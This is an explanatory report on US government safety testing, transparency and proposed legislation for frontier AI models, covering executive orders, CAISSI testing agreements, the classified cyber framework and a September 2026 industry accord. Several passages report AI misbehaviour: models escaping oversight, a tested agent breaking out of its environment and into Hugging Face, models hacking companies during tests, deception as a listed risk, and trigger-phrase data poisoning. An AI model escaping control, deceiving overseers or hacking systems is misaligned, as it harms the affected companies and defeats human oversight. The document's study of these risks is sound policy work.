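# Government safety testing and transparency rules for AI models used in defence, infrastructure and finance

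## The proposals in outline and how they arose

Safety testing and transparency rules for AI models let a government learn what a powerful model can do, and how it might fail, before armies, companies and the public come to depend on it. As of December 2026, this testing is voluntary for developers in the United States. Several members of Congress want to make it compulsory, in large part for reasons of national security. China and the European Union already have compulsory checks. The American proposals would affect many users of AI, but the debate is most often about the armed forces, banks, and operators of critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as electricity and water whose failure would seriously harm the country.

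### Basic terms

An AI model is the component of a computer system that turns an input, such as a question or a page of code, into an output. The models in dispute are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a contract, repair a program or summarise an intelligence report. How a model responds to an input depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model predicts its training data well. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable at the time. Because that description is too loose for a statute, laws define the group by the computing power used in training, the developer's spending or the models' measured ability.

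A developer deploys a model externally when it releases the model to customers or the public, and internally when it uses the model within the company, for instance to write software or run experiments. Internal deployment has entered the debate because a model can do harm before any customer has seen it. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders that cited models escaping human oversight and committing computer crimes. The signers wanted more examination of models before either kind of deployment, and complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models.

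An evaluation is a structured test with set tasks and a scoring rule. For example, testers might give the model fifty programs with known security holes and count how many it breaks into. Red-teaming is less structured. People act as attackers and look for any flaws they can find. Testers can examine a model with or without its safeguards, which are the training, filters and access limits that developers add to prevent misuse or harmful behaviour. Testing without safeguards shows what the model is able to do, which matters if someone steals the weights or gets around its refusals. Testing with safeguards shows how hard they are to get past. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that, as of November 2025, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers were combining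 several safeguards so that the failure of one would do less damage.

Safeguards are less effective in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall such a model once it is released, and a skilled user can train the safeguards out of it. The same review put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap still roughly holds, a government that keeps a dangerous closed model off the market gains only months of protection, though that may be long enough to repair the software the model could have attacked.

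### Three checks under one name

"Testing before deployment" can mean testing a general model before its developer releases it, testing a model before an army, a utility or a bank accepts it, or approving one particular application. To distinguish these, suppose a developer has just trained a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and an electricity company wants to use it.

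*Pre-deployment testing*, in the narrow sense, happens before a model is released. The developer gives government or outside testers access to the model. The testers do not know who the customers will be, so they examine what the model could do in anybody's hands, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a company's network unaided or deceive the people supervising it. Because a bad result concerns everyone, the remedies are broad. The developer delays the release, strengthens the safeguards or restricts who gets access. President Donald Trump's June 2026 order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), provides for a voluntary check of this sort, centred on the model's ability to attack computer systems.

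Suppose the testers find no reason to hold the model back, and it goes on sale. The electricity company then carries out *acceptance testing*, which means trying the model on its own systems before relying on it for a job. Its engineers want to know whether the model reads the company's alarm logs correctly, whether staff notice when it is wrong, and whether the control room can carry on if the supplier withdraws it. The government testers learned none of this, because they never had the alarm logs. A model with no dangerous abilities might still fail these trials because it is unreliable.

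Testers see a model's skill at finding software flaws as a danger, but a utility with old software may want that skill so it can find its own flaws before an attacker does. Trump's order classes models with enough cyber ability as "covered frontier models", which developers may offer to the government for early inspection. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help community banks and local utilities obtain these models where appropriate.

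Military and intelligence buyers at least have a stated standard for acceptance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that requires national-security agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Someone still has to define tests and pass marks for these qualities.

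*Application approval* concerns a single use of a model. Suppose the electricity company has accepted the model, and one team wants it to summarise maintenance reports while another wants it to open and close circuit breakers. The weights and all test results so far are the same for both uses, yet a sensible manager would approve the summaries quickly and might never approve the breakers. The decision depends on what the model can control, who checks its output and how quickly a person can undo a mistake. A bank would likewise assess a model that answers employees' questions differently from one that decides on loans.

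Passing one check is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass the next. Knowledge is also divided, since the developer and the government's testers know the model while the operator knows the control room. A new use requires a new approval even if the model stays the same. An update to the model can mean repeating all three checks, because it changes what was tested. The bills in Congress deal mainly with pre-deployment testing of general models.

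### Other instruments, and the choice of sectors

Testing covers only what testers thought to try while they had access to the model. Two other instruments are meant to fill this gap. A transparency duty requires a developer to tell the public or an authority about a model, its risks or its failures. It can cover events that no test foresaw through incident reports, which notify an authority that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or has escaped control.

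Oversight of training data starts earlier, with the material from which the model learned. It covers provenance, the record of where the data came from and any changes made to it. The main security concern is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to make the model misbehave. The attacker might make the misbehaviour appear only when the input contains a certain phrase, so testers who do not know the phrase could run thousands of evaluations and see nothing wrong. American policy has so far done little in this area. The Congressional Research Service expects that developers who join the government's voluntary scheme may face more probing questions about training data, but this would fall short of a duty to keep records.

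Orders by two presidents of different parties cover much the same sectors. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued in October 2023, told agencies to assess each year how the use of AI might expose critical infrastructure to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyber attacks, and told the Treasury to report on how financial firms should manage AI-specific cyber risks. By January 2024 nine agencies, including the Defense and Treasury departments, had finished a first round of assessments, according to the Associated Press article *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Trump's order of June 2026 puts three departments in charge of frontier-model security: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) through the National Security Agency, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity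 agency, CISA.

These sectors are usually singled out because their failures spread. A faulty AI model at a retailer loses the retailer money, but one that brings down a payment system or power grid also loses money for people who never chose to rely on it, and a hostile state has a motive to cause such a failure. Authorities also already oversee armies, utilities and banks, so there is someone to report a worrying test result to. But the boundaries of the sectors are somewhat arbitrary. American law treats finance as part of critical infrastructure, and Trump's order mentions rural hospitals alongside community banks and local utilities.

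### From the 2023 order to the bills of autumn 2026

Large developers had publicly welcomed outside oversight before Biden signed the 2023 order. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that he went further by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Under the Act, the Commerce Department was to require companies to report on what the order called "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts toward chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against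 such uses.

A model's abilities are hard to establish before testing, so the order also set a temporary threshold based on computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote a replacement, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

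Developers above the threshold had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the training process, who held the model weights and how securely, and the results of red-team tests. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) described this as a duty to share safety results before public release, but the text in the Federal Register required reports "on an ongoing basis" and tied none of them to a release date. The reporting section also set no pass mark, did not provide for independent testers and gave no one the power to stop a release. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar". But when the duty took effect in January 2024, there was no common standard for the tests, and the government was due to receive only the companies'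 own results.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. According to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Akin Gump, developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ operations would report to the department every quarter on their plans for the following six months, and would then answer follow-up questions.

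Critics doubted that the president had the power to do any of this. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, argued that the Defense Production Act defines "national defense" narrowly, that earlier presidents had used the law for tangible shortages and production crises, and that Biden had stretched it into a power to regulate AI. The order's drafters had partly anticipated this objection by justifying the reports as a way to verify that safe and reliable AI would be available for defence and critical infrastructure. Whether that justification is enough depends on how far a law about production extends to information about a product's safety. Any future president who used the Act to regulate AI would face the same objection.

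Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that this immediately halted the safety and transparency requirements. The White House later justified the revocation in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), writing that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The order had lasted less than fifteen months. Its revocation gives those who now want a statute a practical argument, because a president can end an executive order alone.

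The US government moved back toward testing AI models in the spring of 2026. In April, the developer Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could independently exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications. About a month later, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to submit models for government testing before release, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. The Commerce Department centre responsible for the testing was first called the AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and is now CAISSI.

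Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order said it did not authorise compulsory licensing, under which a developer would need official approval to release a model. Although this arrangement is voluntary, the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

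On 29 September Trump and the heads or founders of leading AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It too is voluntary, although it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Members of Congress had begun drafting before the accord. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that Senate negotiators wanted to give the government the power to block unsafe models and to place a legal duty of care on AI firms. By early December there were three detailed proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce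 Department, set up a system of evaluations for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties, and just one of them was a Republican.

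## Which models and which uses a rule would cover

Lawmakers have tried four ways of deciding which models a rule covers: the computing power used in training, the money a developer spends or earns, what the model can do, and what it is used for. Some American bills combine two of these. The choice matters to banks and utilities because many of the models they depend on are far less advanced than frontier models.

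### Training compute

The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers) used to train a model. Biden's 2023 order set it as a temporary threshold. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would cover any AI system trained with more than that amount. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports the same threshold in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a federal discussion draft of June 2026. The July text of that draft's successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also used it.

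A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. For a language model it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The same formula gives a rough figure for simpler models, with training examples in place of tokens. The four models below are invented.

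| Model | Parameters | Tokens or examples | Operations | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large language model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 times the line |
| Mid-sized language model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 1/16 |
| Electricity-demand forecaster | 10 million | 1 billion | 6 × 10¹⁶ | less than a billionth |
| Loan-scoring formula | 50 | 100 million (1 million loans, 100 passes) | 3 × 10¹⁰ | less than a trillionth |

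N should include only the parameters that the model uses for each token, which in many large models are a small share of the total. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold.

Compute is attractive to lawmakers because it is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it is a proxy for danger. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* discusses compute thresholds as an example of misspecification, where a rule's wording departs from its purpose. The purpose here is to find dangerous models, and two developments have weakened the link between a model's danger and the size of its original training run.

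The first is later training. Developers now use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. A model might take 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train initially and another 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The FRONTIER Act would count both, because its definition expressly includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of material) and reinforcement learning. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no such wording, so a developer could argue that only the initial training counts. Neither definition mentions the computation used to generate training data with another model, although a small model can gain much of a large one's skill by learning from its outputs.

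The other is computation at the time of use. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model in the table needs about 7 × 10¹³ operations for a 500-token answer. If a user has it make a thousand attempts at a hard problem, each 100,000 tokens long, and keeps the best, it needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 200,000 times as many. This may solve problems that the short answer would not. The training figure is 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations in both cases.

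An official could correct for some of this by changing the threshold, but the July FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Department only to raise it. The department would review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. Yet those gains are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach a given ability with less computation. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose any new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

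### Money

Spending and revenue tests apply to the developer, mainly to keep heavy duties off small companies. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer also has gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the top tier would cover roughly five companies.

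The June draft required a company to have $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. The LessWrong writer had objected to this in an earlier post, because a laboratory with rich investors and nothing to sell could train frontier models without being covered. The July text removed the revenue requirement from the lowest tier and counts spending regardless of how a company's accountants classify it. This only partly closes the gap, because the upper tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory with no sales would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $20 billion.

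Money is also a poor guide to danger once abilities spread to more models. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, separate from SB 315, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. There is still a case for regulating companies. A commentator quoted at length in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* prefers to regulate frontier laboratories rather than their models, partly because American courts may treat limits on a language model as limits on speech.

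### Ability and the "covered frontier model"

Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to identify the models that worry lawmakers. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. It sets no compute threshold. A board of officials and outside experts would develop the tests that determine what counts as high performance, and a provider could contest the need to register its model. The phrase "could be modified" is broad, since a skilled user can teach a general model many things its developer left out. It also makes it hard to tell which models are covered, because someone has to try the modifications to find out.

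Trump's June 2026 order is narrower, defining a "covered frontier model" as one whose ability to attack computer systems passes a threshold. Officials set that threshold through a classified benchmarking process, which scores models on a standard set of tasks. Under the Federal Register text, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies, and the government shares its assessments with them "as appropriate".

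The administration then wrote a framework to implement the order, and kept that private too. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. That wording sounds wider than the order's, which mentions only cyber abilities. A September follow-up, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), reported that officials showed the final text to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so people in the industry were relying largely on memory. One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

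This may be tolerable for a leading company, which talks to the government constantly, knows its model is among the best, and can ask, but it is harder for a company slightly behind. That company can calculate its training compute to within a few per cent, but it cannot run the classified tests, so it cannot predict whether its next model will qualify or plan a release date around a review of up to 30 days. To find out whether the model qualifies, it has to show an unfinished product to an intelligence agency. Axios reported that companies not invited to the August briefing did not know what the framework contained, although many with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside it.

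There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a published set of hacking tasks might help attackers, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons are weaker for the general rule, such as which kinds of attack count and how much skill is too much, which the government could describe without revealing any tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raised another objection, that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres with security clearances assess the work, which would preserve the secrecy. While the scheme is voluntary, a developer that misjudges the threshold breaks no law. If Congress attached fines to the same hidden threshold, companies could fairly complain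 that they couldn't tell when the law applied to them.

### Intended use, and the gap between the two kinds of rule

A rule can cover models based on what they are used for, regardless of how they were made. The EU's AI Act largely works this way, with stricter rules for riskier uses, according to 2024 notes on the law blog The Laboratorium. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to meet certain duties, including reporting serious incidents.

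Thresholds based on compute miss most of the models in service in the sectors that Washington says it is most worried about. Lenders use the loan-scoring formula in the table to decide who gets credit, and a grid operator uses the demand forecaster to help decide which power stations to run. Both are far below the 10²⁶ threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help, because Congress would have to cut it more than a billionfold to reach the forecaster, and it would then also cover a huge number of harmless programs. An ability test like the one in Trump's order would also miss both models, since neither can hack computer systems.

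The kinds of harm the bills cover also leave these models out. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A grid model whose error about a heatwave causes a blackout has done none of these. The bill's definition of property excludes losses in the value of equity, so a fall in share prices would not count towards the $1 billion either. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists threats to critical infrastructure among the incidents it covers, but it requires testing only for systems above 10²⁶.

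A rule based on use covers the loan formula and the forecaster from the day someone installs them, however small they are. But it misses a general model that can break into a utility's network, because the model has no regulated use while it sits on its developer's servers, and a criminal who uses it will not apply for approval. The rule also puts the burden on the bank or utility, which usually cannot inspect the model's training or run it with its safeguards turned off. A government therefore needs both kinds of rule to cover both dangers.

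The distinction could also decide who regulates. The June draft would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, while leaving states free to regulate how models are used. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that many state laws mix the two, for instance by requiring paperwork before the release of systems that employers will later use.

### Hard cases

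*Fine-tuned versions.* A bank might download a trillion-parameter model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tune it on a billion tokens of its own documents. By the same formula, this adds 6 × 10²¹ operations, a twenty-thousandth of the original. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would probably treat the bank as a developer if the change were substantial, because its definition includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. The new version would seem to be a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act, which also counts the operations in the original training run, but it is less clear that the bank "has trained" one. If it has, a big bank would easily meet the $50 million revenue test, and its AI spending would determine its tier. The added computation is a poor measure of the danger, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

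Testing before release matters most for open-weight models because the developer cannot take them back. The executive order makes no exception for them, but the August framework left them out, and Axios reported that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies at the same briefing that they were considering including them. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to do so. The bills are clearer, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment to include an open-source release and the FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification.

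*Foreign models.* A voluntary American scheme depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. The FRONTIER Act would reach further, because it covers models used in American interstate or foreign commerce. But a fine would have little effect on a developer with no American office or assets, and the model's weights may already be on thousands of computers. A rule based on use works better here, because an American bank that installs Qwen has an American supervisor, who can ask the same questions about it as about a model from California.

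*Models used only inside the developer.* Several of the triggers depend on a release, which may never happen for these models. The period in Warner's bill starts 21 days before a model enters commerce, and the executive order's 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners. In August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which leaves out the months when employees may already be using them. The FRONTIER Act also defines deployment as giving a model to outsiders, but a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a big enough model. A developer in one of the upper tiers must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether to use the model internally.

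## How the United States tests models under voluntary agreements

American developers offer their models for voluntary testing under agreements with CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and under the cyber review that Trump ordered in June 2026. The two arrangements overlap. In September six companies also promised to check their own safety controls and have them audited.

### The agreements with CAISSI

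OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, these gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, access to each company's major new models before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported, CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

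*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted in May that the administration had disclosed neither the details of the agreements nor any controls it expected to impose after a bad result. Outsiders therefore don't know which models a company must offer for testing, how long before release it must offer them, or whether it may release a model before testing ends.

Slightly more is known about testers' access to the models. NIST's 5 May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

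NIST did not say whether testers receive a model's weights or only use the model through an interface while it runs on the developer's computers. With an interface, testers can alter the model only as far as the developer allows. The developer may also be able to see their questions, which is a problem if the questions concern weapons design. With the weights, testers can run the model on isolated machines, train it further to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and examine its internal calculations. But the government then has to guard files that foreign intelligence services would want to steal. The Congressional Research Service has a similar concern about the June order, which could concentrate sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems.

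CAISI can get help from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) group. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, which gives a small standards office access to experts on weapons and disease. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes TRAINS as the body that evaluates the models. NIST describes a looser arrangement, in which evaluators from across government may join a test and experts regularly give feedback through the group. NIST's account is probably more reliable, since its own centre, CAISI, convenes TRAINS.

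By 5 May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. The number of models checked before release may be smaller, because one model can go through several evaluations and the total may include assessments after release, which the agreements also cover. NIST gave no breakdown.

The results go to the government and presumably to the developer, since NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the aims of the agreements. No published rule requires a developer to delay a launch or repair a fault that the testers find. The centre used to publish some of its work, such as a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other language models, but it has stopped publishing its reports. Congress began asking why in August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by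 ABC News on 8 November.

### Who controls the testing centre

The Associated Press described CAISI as a weak institution with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the acting director.

The report's most serious claim was that CAISSI officials had recently been told to answer informally to a White House office. It relied on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. That would be weak evidence alone, but a month earlier Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar story from the news site The Information. In that account, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would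 report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

The Information cited a White House official and a senior Commerce Department official, who were not the Associated Press's sources. The White House official defended the move, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to the White House's decisions on AI. One account describes a planned transfer of three people, and the other describes an informal request. No official has responded to either account on the record. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department, and the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.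 Despite these gaps, the White House has probably taken more direct control of the centre.

It is harder to tell whether this has affected any test. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, but ABC's report gives no example. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI was never as independent as a central bank, because it already answered to a member of the president's cabinet. The end of publication may matter more than the change of reporting line. People outside government cannot check CAISI reports they have never seen, whereas the government publishes its car crash-test data, so outside engineers can catch an error or a flattering result.

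### The review under Executive Order 14409

Trump's June order, as printed in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design the cyber review together and also gives each its own tasks.

Before deciding that a model is covered, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. The director need not consult the Commerce Department, although its testing centre has the longest record of evaluating these models. The three lead agencies consult the department only when they design the process, through the director of NIST. Reuters reports that CAISSI plays a role in the resulting framework but does not specify the role.

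The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software flaws. If several companies and agencies scan the same widely used program with powerful models, they may all find the same flaw, or report more flaws than the program's maintainers can fix. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate this scanning, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to fix first. The administration launched it in mid-July, about two weeks after the order's deadline. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. CISA issues binding instructions to protect civilian federal systems.

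A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered and, if it is, give officials access for the 30-day review. The order requires suitable protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, including against leaks by insiders. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

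For example, a developer that plans to give its model to partners on 1 March could give the government access on 30 January. The order does not specify how long the partners have exclusive access, or any date or condition for public release. It also does not specify what the developer should do if the government finds something alarming in those 30 days.

The order sets no criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists complained that, without public criteria, nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. It proposed that NIST publish criteria based on what each partner does. A small electricity company, for example, could then tell whether it was worth applying.

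Section 3(c) of the order bars officials from citing the review as authority for compulsory licences, preclearance or permits. It does not ban such requirements outright, because another provision preserves the powers departments already have under other laws. Less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed an export restriction on two Anthropic models. A developer that felt pressured could not sue under section 3(c), because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

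### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to turn this outline into a working framework. On 3 August, a White House official announced that the details were final. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results.

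Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had still not released the framework by 10 September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition from the left and right that wanted it published, and noted that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. It was still unpublished by mid-October, and Conner wrote that it was also unclear whether the framework stops American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would matter to countries such as the United Kingdom that have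 their own testing bodies.

In the days before the announcement, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Measuring hacking ability is relevant to such incidents, but both happened while the companies were testing their models. A government review that begins a month before release may start after similar tests have already gone wrong.

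### Does the government already approve releases?

In their December article on the three bills, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote that the administration already runs an approval system in practice. The title of Conner's October analysis likewise calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". If they are right, Congress is mainly deciding whether to write into law a power to hold back models that officials already have.

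On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers the administration had approved. Hours later Anthropic announced that the government had allowed it to restore access to Mythos 5, one of the two models under the export restriction, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, called this vetting unprecedented. OpenAI complied but objected to making "this kind of government access process" the long-term default. It expected to release the model more broadly within weeks.

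There were also signs that the government was influencing who could use new models. In the spring, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Claude Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, beyond the roughly 50 that already had it. In July a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials were deciding which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. Until then, the developers had made that choice themselves.

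The White House had rejected this description before the December article appeared. In July, an official told CNBC that it does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. That may be formally correct, since OpenAI acted on a request and no general rule required it to wait for approval. But if a company can offer a model only to customers on a list that officials have approved, those officials control much of its release. The request would also have been hard to refuse, because it came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw two models.

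The claim therefore holds for at least a few of the most capable models in June and July, but it is less certain for the period since August. The framework may have replaced these improvised decisions with a limited review that companies can decline, or it may have made them routine. Its text would help to show which. Even where officials controlled access, the system lacked many of the features expected of statutory licensing, such as published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a way to appeal.

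### The September accord and its deadlines

The accord of 29 September instead asks companies to build up their own checks. Its six signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Musk's company as xAI, while later reports list it as SpaceX. Microsoft, one of the five companies that had testing agreements with CAISI in May, did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among those five.

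The two-page document set no dates. In early December, the companies agreed on some dates with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. The table pairs the four commitments that Mascellino describes with the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Commitment in the accord | Next step | Deadline |
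|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
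| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the other three | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord's controls are supposed to address cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. They apply during training, which the June order does not cover, so they could in principle catch incidents that a review shortly before release would miss.

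Auditors under the accord assess whether a company's controls are working, whereas the government's testers try to find out what a model can do. An auditor could report that the company ran every check it had promised, even if those checks were too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. Companies must hire auditors by the end of December but have another month to settle their minimum standards, so an auditor who started work on 1 January might have no agreed standard to audit against. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

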